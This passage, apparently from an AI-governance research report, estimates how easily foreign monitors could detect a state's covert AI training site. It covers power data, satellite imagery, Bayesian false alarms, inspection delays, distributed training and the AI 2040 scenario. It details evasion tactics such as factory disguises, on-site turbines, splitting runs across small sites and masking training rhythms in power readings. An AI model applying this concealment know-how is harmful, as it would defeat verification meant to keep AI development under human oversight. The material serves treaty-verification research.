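Malaysian authorities have been looking for cryptocurrency miners because many of them steal electricity. Between 2020 and August 2025, they found 13,827 premises using electricity illegally to mine, according to Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025). The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, lost 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion.

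At an assumed price of 0.5 ringgit per kWh, that would pay for about 9 TWh, an average of roughly 180 MW over the period. This is close to the 120 to 160 MW that Luxor's hashrate estimate implies for the country in 2026, although the two figures cover different years. If the mines ran for a year on average, each drew about 75 kW, less than a hundredth of the reference site's 10 MW.

The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025) mentions smart-meter monitoring and an internal database of suspected premises. An energy balance of a neighborhood's supply lines can narrow the search. *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity* (Ngo, 2025) relays a Bloomberg account in which drones look for unusual heat and officers carry handheld sensors that detect abnormal power use. Some investigations begin when residents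 complain about strange bird noises, which turn out to be recordings that miners play to cover the sound of their machines.

These methods can detect much smaller loads than any method a foreign monitor could use from a distance. A drone just above a row of shops can pick out a warm roof that a satellite would average with its surroundings. The investigators also had the utility's data and the legal power to enter buildings. Nobody knows how many mines they missed, so the 13,827 they found can't be turned into a detection rate. The search also relied on signs of electricity theft, so it was less likely to find mines whose operators paid for their power.

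### Kazakhstan, Iran and Venezuela

Many Chinese miners moved to Kazakhstan after the ban, and the country's hashrate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021. At 27 MW per EH/s, which is probably too low for the machines of that year, this was at least 740 MW. Kazakhstan's average demand is only about 13,000 MW, so the extra load strained the grid. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance describes repeated power cuts towards the end of the year, after which the government raised taxes on mining and began cracking down on unregistered mines.

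In February 2022, Kazakhstan's energy ministry reported that it had disconnected 13 illegal cryptocurrency mines with a combined load of about 200 MW. The following month, financial investigators reported closing 106 mines and linked some to influential businessmen. The 13 mines averaged about 15 MW each, well above the load of the smallest reference site. A utility would have trouble overlooking a new 15 MW customer, so it seems more likely that someone knew about these mines and let them run until electricity became scarce.

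Iran shows how unreliable both kinds of evidence can be. Iranian officials have offered rewards for reports of illegal mining machines and have blamed such machines for well over 1,000 MW of demand. Luxor's estimate for mid-2025, 7 EH/s, corresponds to only 140 to 190 MW. Officials have a reason to exaggerate illegal mining when they must explain blackouts, while sanctions give miners a reason to hide their location. The machines are also probably old and inefficient, so they would draw more power for the same hash rate. The true figure could be anywhere between the two.

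Philpot reports that Iran's hashrate then fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes on Iranian military and energy infrastructure in late February 2026 left the grid under emergency management. The strikes, rather than policing, caused the drop. He describes Iranian mining as linked to the state, which used it to get around sanctions.

Venezuela is an even closer match to a government breaking its own rule. It reaffirmed a total ban on mining on 7 May 2026, yet Philpot's estimate for the country rose from 5 to 6 EH/s that quarter. He cites El Sultán, who wrote a report on Venezuelan mining for Luxor and says that the state runs most of it, using power that the grid can't otherwise deliver. The police raid private miners who draw power from the residential grid, but this enforcement could hardly reveal the state's own mines. The increase is small and the estimate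 rough, so it isn't clear that the state has added any machines.

### How far a training run resembles these cases

Cryptocurrency mining machines work independently and need only a slow internet connection, so a miner can spread 10 MW over a hundred shops and lose one without affecting the rest. Training chips are much harder to scatter because they exchange data at every step, although an operator could split a run over several sites by accepting slower training. A 10 MW training site would therefore usually be one conspicuous load, more like a Kazakh mine than a Malaysian one.

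Luxor's chief operating officer, quoted by Philpot, says mines can also power down instantly when electricity is short, while the AI data centers replacing them can't yet. Mines can use basic buildings, but AI servers usually need better cooling, faster networks and a more reliable power supply, according to TheEnergyMag. A training run can save its progress and stop for an inspection, but each day it is stopped delays the finished model, and the cooling equipment would still be there during the inspection.

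Miners depend on cheap electricity, so investigators can start with places where power is subsidized or easy to steal. A government racing to train a model could afford any normal price, so it wouldn't need to choose such places. A 100-day run at the 100 MW site would use 240 GWh, which would cost $24 million at 10 cents per kWh, compared with around $2 billion for 70,000 H100s at $30,000 each.

The Soviet plants are a better guide than the mines because the state protected them. The utility, the police and the censors would help hide a covert training site, as they did at Verkh Neyvinsk. Reeves succeeded partly because Soviet engineers and journalists kept publishing details about the grid that seemed harmless on their own. A government today might publish less, but it can't hide its transmission lines from satellites.

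The cases also share a bias. Each is public only because somebody eventually found the load or released a file about it, so a plant or mine that nobody noticed would be missing from the record. None of them shows foreigners using power data to discover a 10 or 100 MW site they had no other reason to suspect. If intelligence services have done this, they have good reason to keep it secret.

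## How likely detection is at each size of site

Nobody knows what share of hidden sites foreign monitors find, because the sites they miss are never recorded. A rough estimate has to start from the signals an operator can't remove and the people who could detect them.

### The strongest signal in each case

The table assumes that a state is hiding the site and controls its own utilities. Each cell gives the strongest remaining signal, then who can read it. "Evidence" means outsiders have read such a signal at a site of roughly that size. "Judgment" means the cell is based on calculation or results from other kinds of site.

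| Facility power | Public grid | Gas turbines on site | Power taken from a factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Steady load in the utility's records; the utility, or a foreign service with access to its systems (judgment) | Noise and hot exhaust; neighbors, or an analyst already watching the site (judgment) | The computers themselves; staff, or an inspector inside (judgment) |
| 100 MW | Cooling equipment and a substation; anyone who buys sharp satellite images (evidence) | Four or five turbines with hot exhaust; satellite analysts (judgment) | New cooling equipment and transformers outside the plant; satellite analysts (judgment) |
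| 1,000 MW | High-voltage lines and large substations; anyone who buys satellite images (evidence) | Rows of 33 or more turbines; anyone who buys satellite images (evidence) | Smelters that stop while their power stations keep running; intelligence services and metal analysts (judgment) |

Only three of the nine cells rest on evidence, and in each case analysts already had a reason to look at the site. The CIA suspected Verkh Neyvinsk before it counted the power lines there, and xAI had announced its data centers. For the 100 MW cell, the best Chinese example is a data center in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, the cooling equipment and Huawei's disclosures to estimate that the computers there can draw 170 MW. So analysts can read the signal in China, at least when the owner isn't hiding anything.

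The choice of chip also affects how large a site must be. The Huawei chips at Horinger provide the computing power of 81,000 H100s and use 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling. With chips like these, the 100 MW reference site would hold about 37,000 H100-equivalents instead of 70,000. A state that had to rely on them would need a site about twice as large for the same training run, which would be easier to see.

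The power source affects the chance of detection most at 100 MW. A 1,000 MW site has something very large in view whatever its power source, and a 10 MW site is hard to pick out without an informant or access to the utility's data. At 100 MW, a new site on the grid has to add a substation, which a factory already has. Teague and colleagues likewise consider data centers disguised as industry a likelier way to evade a treaty than underwater ones.

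### Why most alarms would be false

A monitor who searches a whole country will flag many innocent sites. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged site is the covert one:

Chance that a flagged site is covert = expected covert sites flagged ÷ expected sites flagged in total

Suppose one of 10,000 candidate sites is covert, and a method flags 95% of covert sites and 5% of innocent ones. It will flag about 500 of the 9,999 innocent sites and has a 95% chance of flagging the covert one. A given flagged site therefore has about a 0.2% chance (0.95 ÷ 501) of being covert.

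The search is still useful because it cuts the list from 10,000 sites to about 500. A second method can then check those. If it is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, it will clear all but 25 of the innocent sites. The chance that a site flagged by both methods is the covert one rises to 3.5%.

The next table shows how the result depends on the number of candidates. Each signal has the same accuracy as in the example, and a site has to trigger all of them.

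| Candidates | One signal | Two independent signals | Three independent signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 78% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 27% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 41% |

Each of the three rows is realistic for some size of site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW, and 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. Epoch AI lists only two AI data centers whose computers draw more than 1,000 MW. Adding the largest smelters and steelworks might bring the candidates at that size to around 100, and two good signals would then be enough to justify an inspection. A search for a 10 MW site disguised as an ordinary business could involve far more than 10,000 candidates.

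Requiring several signals makes a covert site easier to miss, because the site has to trigger every one of them. With three signals, it would do so only 86% of the time. The example is also based on the assumption that a covert site exists. If the chance of that were only 10%, the 0.2% would fall to 0.02%.

### When two signals count as one

How much a second signal helps depends on whether the two methods make different mistakes. A count of cooling fans and a thermal image of the same fans would both mislead an analyst about a large cold-storage warehouse. If 60% of the innocent sites flagged by the first method also triggered the second, 300 false alarms would remain instead of 25. Each remaining site would then have a 0.3% chance of being the right one, hardly better than before.

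Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and electricity data as independent channels, so combining them narrows the list of possible sites more than either does alone. This is right for a criminal hiding from the utility, but a state hiding from foreigners may falsify the electricity data. Two records from the same government are even less reliable as a check on each other, because officials who falsify one have every reason to make the other match.

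If a site's electricity account and energy permit each had the accuracy used above, and their errors were independent, finding nothing wrong in either would reduce the odds that the site is covert by a factor of 361. But if there were an even chance that officials had falsified both records for a covert site so that neither raised suspicion, two clean records would reduce the odds by less than half. If falsification were certain, clean records would give no reassurance.

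A monitor therefore gains more from evidence the state doesn't control, such as satellite images or a foreign manufacturer's record of a transformer order. An informant at the utility is also more useful than the utility's official records, even though both describe the same meter, because the state doesn't control what the informant passes on.

### The published detection floor

Koopmanschap and Barten give the most explicit published estimate of the size below which monitors would miss a site. If nobody is concealing the sites, they expect monitors to find most capacity at sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the share found to fall sharply below that size. If a state is actively concealing them, they can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

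That range equals 10 to 100 MW at their figure of 1 kW per chip, or 14 to 140 MW at the 1.4 kW per chip used for the reference sites. The 100 MW reference site, with about 70,000 H100s, falls within the range at either figure.

They reason that a smaller site gives off weaker signals and resembles more buildings. It also employs fewer people, so there are fewer traces for informants or public documents to reveal. They compare the search for hidden sites with a treaty body's two other tasks, stopping declared sites from breaking the rules and keeping new chips from going missing. They expect the search to fail first as the compute limit falls, because it concerns chips nobody can locate, while the other tasks concern chips that somebody has already counted.

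If the treaty body tracks every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow. Koopmanschap and Barten say the search then only has to succeed when the agreement begins. That helps with old chips in storage, since monitors could look for the same stock for years. It helps less once a state switches the chips on, because a run may be over in 100 days.

They are more pessimistic about power monitoring than the evidence on turbines justifies. They say a state can defeat it fairly easily at any scale by generating its own electricity, and they expect policies that encourage data centers to supply their own power to make this look normal. On-site generation does remove the site from the utility's records, but satellites can see the turbines and their hot exhaust.

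Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on Clymer's classifier alone, and that active concealment needs more investigation and carries large uncertainty. They assess only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what would follow a detection. "Can't rule out" is also a weak claim, compatible with either a 5% or a 95% chance of escaping detection.

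Any estimate of the chance of detection involves guesswork. Suppose a state like China builds one covert site and runs it for 100 days while foreign intelligence services are actively searching. They would probably have a more than 90% chance of flagging a 1,000 MW site as a suspected data center before the run ended. For a 100 MW site, the chance might be anywhere from 30 to 70%, near the bottom of that range if the site is inside a working factory and near the top if it has its own turbines. For a 10 MW site, it is probably below 10%, unless an insider reveals the site.

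### How expectations have changed

Researchers were at first more optimistic about detecting sites by their heat and electricity use. In August 2024, Wasil and colleagues called infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because heat is hard to mask. They also expected a reasonably accurate measurement of a site's energy use to show whether it exceeded the permitted size. They listed ways to evade both methods, including putting the data center inside a power plant or pumping its heat into a large body of water, but hoped that each of several imperfect methods would catch what the others missed.

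Scher and Thiergart were more skeptical three months later, mainly because they considered smaller sites. They describe a run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites of 5,000 chips. Each site would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they think is too little for power monitoring to pick out. Distributed training would make the run more expensive, but they think a government could afford it.

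Splitting a run also gives monitors more chances to find it. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that monitors found at least one would be 64%. At 2% per site, it would still be 33%. However, the chances probably wouldn't be independent. If all the sites used the same disguise, monitors who failed to recognize it at one site would probably miss it at all 20. But if they discovered one site, analysts would know what to look for elsewhere.

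By 2025, Baker and colleagues treated satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements, which a state could evade even if the monitor used them well. They argue that imagery still makes concealment harder. A state that has to build underground or inside a fake factory will pay more and need more accomplices, any of whom could reveal the project.

Many people could inform on a covert training run. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts generally exclude the people who built and maintained the data centers. A secret program could manage with fewer people, and Baker and colleagues warn that AI systems that do the engineering themselves would reduce the number further.

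The three papers disagree less than their tone suggests. Later authors worried more about small sites and determined states, but Wasil and colleagues already doubted that rough energy measurements would catch small violations, and Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring data centers alongside chips. None of the three tested a method on a site that somebody was trying to hide.

### What Epoch AI has found

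Epoch AI's database is the closest thing to a public test of how many AI data centers outsiders can locate, but reports of its results conflict. TechSpot wrote that obscure facilities missing from the database accounted for roughly 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide, which would mean Epoch AI had found the facilities that account for the other 85%.

Epoch AI's original announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), gives the 15% figure the opposite meaning, as the share the database had found. It says that the 13 American data centers covered held about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten read the figure correctly but combined it with a later world total of 20.2 million. On 31 March 2026, when the total was that high, the database covered 5.2 million, or 26%, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost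 of an Epoch AI analysis.

Coverage has since grown quickly. Epoch AI reported 44% coverage across 86 sites in September 2026 and estimated 45% in November. By the end of November it listed 99 sites with a combined facility power of 20,400 MW, an average of about 206 MW each.

Epoch AI usually starts from an announcement or a news report, so its 45% coverage doesn't show how likely a covert site is to be discovered. Its database also gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the other 55% isn't necessarily hidden.

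A monitor also cannot find a covert site by subtracting the known chips from the world total, because the errors are much larger than the site, as they are in a national energy balance. The 70,000 H100s at the 100 MW reference site are 0.35% of the world total of 20.2 million, and the 700,000 at the 1,000 MW site are 3.5%. The 90% confidence interval for Epoch AI's coverage is 48 percentage points wide.

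### From suspicion to proof

Satellite images can strongly suggest that a building is a data center, but someone usually has to go inside to prove that it contains undeclared AI chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the accused state five days to explain itself and sets a 24-hour deadline for access. If the Executive Council took another three or four days to approve the inspection, the whole process would last about ten days.

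The Chemical Weapons Convention has a comparable procedure. A state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. It must let them through the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival, and the inspection can last 84 hours unless both sides extend it. With the minimum notice and no extension, the whole process can take up to eight and a half days. No state asked for such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the timetable is untested.

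Actual visits to suspected nuclear sites have taken much longer to arrange:

| Site | Public disclosure | First inspection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow, Iran | September 2009 | October 2009 | 1 month |
| Natanz, Iran | August 2002 | February 2003 | 6 months |
| Kumchang-ri, North Korea | August 1998 | May 1999 | 9 months |

American officials suspected that there was an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri, and satellite images couldn't settle the question. It proved to be an expensive false alarm when, after months of negotiation, inspectors found a large complex of empty tunnels.

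How much delay a treaty can tolerate depends on its training limit. The next table shows how long each reference site would need to reach three of the proposed limits.

| Facility power | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 4 days | 42 days | 11 years |
| 100 MW | 10 hours | 4 days | 14 months |
| 1,000 MW | 1 hour | 10 hours | 42 days |

If a monitor made an accusation on the first day of a 100-day run, a ten-day procedure would interrupt the run with 90% of the computing left. A procedure as slow as the one at Fordow would interrupt it about a third of the way through, and one as slow as the one at Natanz would end months after the run had finished. Even the ten-day procedure would be too slow to stop any of the reference sites from passing the lowest limit.

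False alarms would add to the delay. At the draft treaty's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, visiting the 500 sites from the Bayes example would take 25 years. A second independent signal would reduce the list to about 26 sites, which would still take more than a year to visit. A third would reduce it to about two.

Wasil and colleagues want a warning to come before the violator gains any meaningful advantage, which for most of these combinations means before the chips start running. Large sites allow time for that because, according to Epoch AI, the data centers in its first survey take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1,000 MW. A 10 MW site in an existing building might need only a few months of work, little of it visible from outside.

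Inspectors who arrive before the chips are installed will find an empty hall with a lot of cooling equipment, which is legal under a treaty that bans only undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest requiring states to register data centers that could later hold AI chips as well as those that already do. They mention 1 MW as a possible threshold, which would cover thousands or tens of thousands of buildings. Registration would burden ordinary businesses, but it would make an unregistered 100 MW hall a violation even before it held any chips.

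## What secrecy costs in time and scale

A state that breaks a training limit openly can use every large data center it controls, and can add turbines, grid connections and factory power without disguising them. A covert run has to fit into sites that foreign monitors might overlook. Monitors would probably miss a 10 MW site and would have roughly an even chance of noticing a 100 MW one, so a covert run is unlikely to get much more than 100 MW at one site.

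### How long the run takes

An open breakout can start with chips that already have electricity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% confidence range: 1.8 to 4.8 million). Chinese companies rent some of these through the cloud, and would presumably lose access to any in foreign data centers once China broke the agreement. If the government could put half the total, 1.4 million, into a single run, the run would draw about 2,000 MW at the reference sites' 1.4 kW per chip.

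The table compares such a run with sites of 1 to 1,000 MW, using the same H100 figures throughout.

| Facility power | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 MW (open breakout) | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days | 3 weeks |
| 1,000 MW | 1 hour | 10 hours | 4 days | 42 days |
| 100 MW | 10 hours | 4 days | 42 days | 14 months |
| 10 MW | 4 days | 42 days | 14 months | 11 years |
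| 1 MW | 42 days | 14 months | 11 years | over 100 years |

If the limit is 10^24 operations, secrecy adds very little time, because a 1 MW site, far too small for satellites to pick out, passes the limit in six weeks. If the limit is 10^27, a 10 MW site takes about 200 times as long as the open breakout, and a 100 MW site about 20 times as long. The state also has to build the 100 MW site first. If that means converting a factory, and the conversion takes four months to a year, the whole 100 MW project lasts between a year and a half and a little over two years.

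A slower run also gives monitors more time to find the site. If they had a 5% chance of discovering it each month, they would have a 7% chance during a 42-day run and about a 50% chance during a 14-month run, and they would almost certainly find it during an 11-year run. Larger sites would have a higher monthly chance of discovery, so building a bigger site to finish sooner wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk.

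Other governments know about an open breakout from the first day. Three weeks gives them little time for diplomacy but enough for a military strike or sabotage. An open breakout therefore makes sense only if the state thinks others will hesitate, or if the run needs so few computing operations that it finishes within days.

### A smaller model instead of a slower run

A covert program could also settle for a smaller model. In a year, a 10 MW site performs about 9×10^25 operations and a 100 MW site about 9×10^26. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1×10^25 operations to train GPT-4 and 6.6×10^25 to train GPT-5, a leading model of 2025. A 10 MW site could therefore match GPT-5's training compute in about nine months, but not Grok 4's, which was several times larger.

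Whether such a model would be worth the risk depends on how much computing others may legally use to train theirs. Under a limit of 10^24, it would use about 90 times as much computing as the largest new legal model, but it might still be weaker than models that companies trained before the agreement. Under a limit of 10^27, the 10 MW site wouldn't break the rule in its first year, and others could legally train a similar model without the effort of hiding it.

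There is also a limit to how long a run is worth continuing. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from earlier work at Epoch AI for the longest sensible training run:

Longest run in years = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

Beyond a certain length, a training run will lose to one that starts later with better chips, better algorithms or a larger budget. The estimated limit, in years, is one divided by the sum of the three growth rates. These are continuous yearly rates, so chips that improve 1.37-fold a year count as 0.31. At recent growth rates the sum is about 2.7, which gives a limit of four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would slow all three kinds of growth, reducing the sum to about 0.5 and allowing runs of about two years.

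A 14-month run at 100 MW would therefore be a poor plan today but a reasonable one under a treaty that slowed everyone down. An 11-year run would make no sense in either case. A covert program that can't obtain more or newer chips gains less by waiting, because only its software improves. If software improved by 50% a year, Rahman's rate under a treaty, the longest sensible run would extend to about two and a half years.

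### Newer chips and better algorithms

The times in the table are for H100s. At the recent rate of improvement, chips five years newer would do about ten times as many operations with the same power, so a 10 MW site full of them would reach 10^27 operations in a little over a year. A treaty body can prevent this only by keeping new chips out of covert programs.

Better algorithms are harder to stop because they work on old chips too. Rahman cites an estimate that they cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a model that would now take 10^27 operations would take about 3.7×10^25, and a 10 MW site of H100s could train it in five months. If a treaty slowed the improvement to 50% a year, training it at the same site would still take more than three years.

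Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a treaty body would have to keep lowering its compute limit for this reason, which would also make the sites it has to find smaller. If the limit stayed at 10^27, the sites would stay large, but a state could eventually train a dangerous model without exceeding the limit.

### Splitting a run over many sites

A state might try to keep the scale of an open breakout by dividing the run among sites that are each too small to notice. If each of n sites has the same chance p of discovery, and the discoveries are independent, then:

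Chance that monitors find at least one site = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If monitors have a 1% chance of detecting each of 100 sites, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and that rises to more than 99% if the chance per site is 5%. So 100 sites of 10 MW would probably be no safer from detection than one site of 1,000 MW unless the chance of detecting each small site was close to 1% or below.

Dividing 100 MW among ten sites has less certain effects. If each site has a 1% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one is discovered is about 10%. That rises to about 40% if each site's chance is 5%, and 65% if it is 10%. A single 100 MW site has perhaps a 30 to 70% chance of discovery, so the state gains a lot from dividing the power in the first case and little or nothing in the last. Nobody knows the real chance for a 10 MW site accurately enough to tell which case applies.

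The discoveries would not be independent if all the sites used the same disguise. Suppose there is an even chance that monitors can see through it. If they can, they have a 2% chance of finding each site, and otherwise they have none. The average chance per site is still 1%, but the chance of finding at least one of the 100 sites falls from 63% to 43%. If either all the sites were found or none were, it would fall to 1%.

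If a covert run is split across 100 sites, finding one removes only about 1% of the computing. The state could close that site, deny that there were any others and continue the run. But if the sites share suppliers and staff, an informant or a delivery record can lead monitors from one site to others.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a hidden 10 MW site would be a violation by itself, because it holds far more than the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. A site below that threshold could be legal on its own, so investigators would have to prove that it was working with others, and Rahman doubts that they always could.

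### How well training works across distant sites

Most connections between distant sites are too slow for ordinary training, which would require the sites to exchange results at every step. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for a while, and the sites then average their changes. They exchange far less data, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation.

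*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites evidence that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on chips spread across continents. According to Rahman, the largest published run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters. It matched the quality of Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-70B, and the chips that trained it spent 94.5% of their time computing rather than waiting for data.

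Training Covenant-72B took 4.8×10^23 operations, which is about half the lowest proposed ban threshold, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4, and less than one two-thousandth of the highest proposed limit. The run shows that useful training is possible over slow connections, but it isn't evidence that anyone could train a frontier model this way.

Rahman built a simulator to estimate results at larger scales. He assumed ordinary internet connections and sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents, each site drawing up to about 22 kW at 1.4 kW per chip. With two sites, about 80% of the computing contributes to the result. That share falls to 60% with seven sites and 37% with 34 sites. Rahman estimates that reaching 10^25 operations this way costs about three times as much as it would at one site.

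Rahman estimates that the hardware for a covert training run of 10^25 operations would cost $31 million. Hardware for 10^26 operations would cost $3.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much for ten times the compute, and would occupy thousands of sites. Rahman calculates that this larger run would produce a model only about as good as one trained at a single site with 2.1×10^25 operations, because small sites lack the memory to train a model of the best size.

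These results assume runs of up to two years. Rahman sized the cheapest setup for each target to just reach it in about that time. In six months, the same hardware would complete only about a quarter of the operations, so a covert program with that deadline would need roughly four times as many chips, and probably more because efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. Rahman says that his examples would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins even in six months, which is true of the largest examples compared with the lowest limit but not of every setup compared with its own target.

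The simulator's efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of the model and 16 billion parameters. Rahman extrapolates to up to 250 times as many copies and acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10^26 operations. He expects new techniques to improve the results, but he assumes, in the evader's favor, that the program has all the training data it needs and that all sites finish their work on time.

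Fewer, larger sites waste less computing. Rahman describes a design by Sevilla and Troynikov, who concluded that it was technically feasible to link 23 large data centers, with a combined power of 10,000 MW, through 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable. But those data centers would average more than 400 MW each, so the design would help a company short of grid capacity much more than a state trying to hide a training run.

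### Rules against split runs

A compute limit works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit stay harmless. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that distributed training threatens the first condition. It suggests that governments could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, limit their memory, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies look for distributed runs.

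Rahman thinks monitoring traffic would probably fail. He has more confidence in chip tracking, whistleblowers and a memory limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that MIRI's draft treaty now includes such a limit, equal to the memory of 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and force its operators to use five times as many sites.

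MIRI also argues that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that one of the technicians visiting them would surely talk. Rahman's figures support this for a run of 10^26 operations, which would need more than 20,000 sites after a fivefold increase. For 10^25 operations, the same increase gives only about 170 sites, which a small team could visit. If each site had a 1% chance of discovery, monitors would find at least one 82% of the time, but at 0.1% each, only 16% of the time.

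*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a more pessimistic critic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure. The paper warns that frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. The results so far don't settle whether that will happen. Runs near the lowest limits already seem feasible without a large site, but a run of 10^27 FLOP would still need a very large number of chips, which a state would first have to obtain without anyone tracking them.

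### Hiding a run inside a declared data center

A state could also train a forbidden model in a data center that inspectors know about, while claiming to run existing models for customers. The state would need no secret power supply, but inspectors could measure the site's electricity use.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) test a method that looks for the repeating rhythm of training steps in a site's power draw and tracks it as it drifts. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and falsely flagged 1% of innocent workloads. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

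Only one of the eight ways tested to hide the rhythm worked. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, hiding the rhythm also required 93 to 267% more computing to get an equally good model.

This is the most direct measurement so far of how much secrecy slows a training run. If the same slowdown applied to a large model, a 42-day run at 1,000 MW would take 81 to 154 days. But the power data were simulated and the training experiments were small, so the slowdown in a real data center could be quite different. The method also requires a trustworthy meter at the site, so it wouldn't help monitors find a site the state hadn't declared.

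### How much a covert project could do in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to model a covert program over many years. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what the group recommends rather than what it predicts. In it, the United States and China agree to control AI development jointly, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

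The scenario's supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal, while the United States competently tries to prevent it. The supplement estimates that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

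These figures are consistent with each other. Under the scenario, the world would have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times as many as in 2026. The next table converts the shares into numbers of chips and adds power and training time, calculated from the reference sites' H100 figures.

| Share of world computing power | H100-equivalents in 2029 | Power if all were H100s | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
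|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low end) | 200,000 | 280 MW | 145 days |
| 0.25% (the branch) | 500,000 | 700 MW | 58 days |
| 0.75% (median) | 1.5 million | 2,100 MW | 19 days |
| 1.4% (high end) | 2.8 million | 3,900 MW | 10 days |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the hidden share as 1.5%. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, contributed some text to the scenario, so his account isn't independent. His figure is slightly above the high end of the interval, so it describes a bad case better than the expected one.

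The group's estimate covers only chips, and its median doesn't account for monitors finding the project later. Any limit imposed by power would be additional. With H100s, even the low end would need 280 MW, and 500,000 chips would be very hard to hide in one place. With chips five years newer, the same computing power would need only about 70 MW. The group thinks monitors would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents eventually.

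According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the table, a project of that size reaches 10^27 operations in less than two weeks, but that is the time for a single run. Superintelligence would take years of research and a great many experiments. In the branch with 500,000 covert chips, companies following the rules use about 100 million for research, or 200 times as many.

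Smuggling estimates offer a check on the group's range for the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is already about 3% of the 20 million in the world, twice the high end of the group's range, but it would be only 0.3% of the scenario's total for 2029. The range therefore looks low for a deal signed today, unless American investigators could trace most of the smuggled chips. It looks more reasonable for a deal signed after world production has grown tenfold.

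#### Objections to the estimate

Some readers think covert projects are less dangerous than they are in the scenario. One commenter in the online discussion of the announcement estimates a more than 70% chance that espionage would uncover such a project. The commenter also believes that most AI chips fail after about five years. If so, a project that needed more than a decade would lose most of its chips long before it finished, unless it could keep obtaining replacements.

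Another commenter worries that researchers will discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. A few hundred thousand hidden chips could then be more than enough. The scenario tries to reduce this risk by slowing algorithmic progress and letting legal computing power grow instead, since covert projects can use published algorithms but not other people's chips.

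The value of hidden chips also depends on what everyone else does. AI Futures Project argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under its plan, which lets legal AI keep improving. They might be decisive if the world had dismantled its chip industry and the covert project spent ten years improving its algorithms. Those chips would draw about 140 MW, so finding a 100 MW site could matter more under a stricter treaty.

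*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the agreement for lacking procedures to settle disputes. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar gives a clear sign of an attack, while experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI project was under way. If that is right, a covert run can succeed without staying completely hidden, as long as the evidence remains doubtful until it finishes. The group's own phrase "unambiguous evidence" also allows for this possibility.

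### When secrecy may cost little

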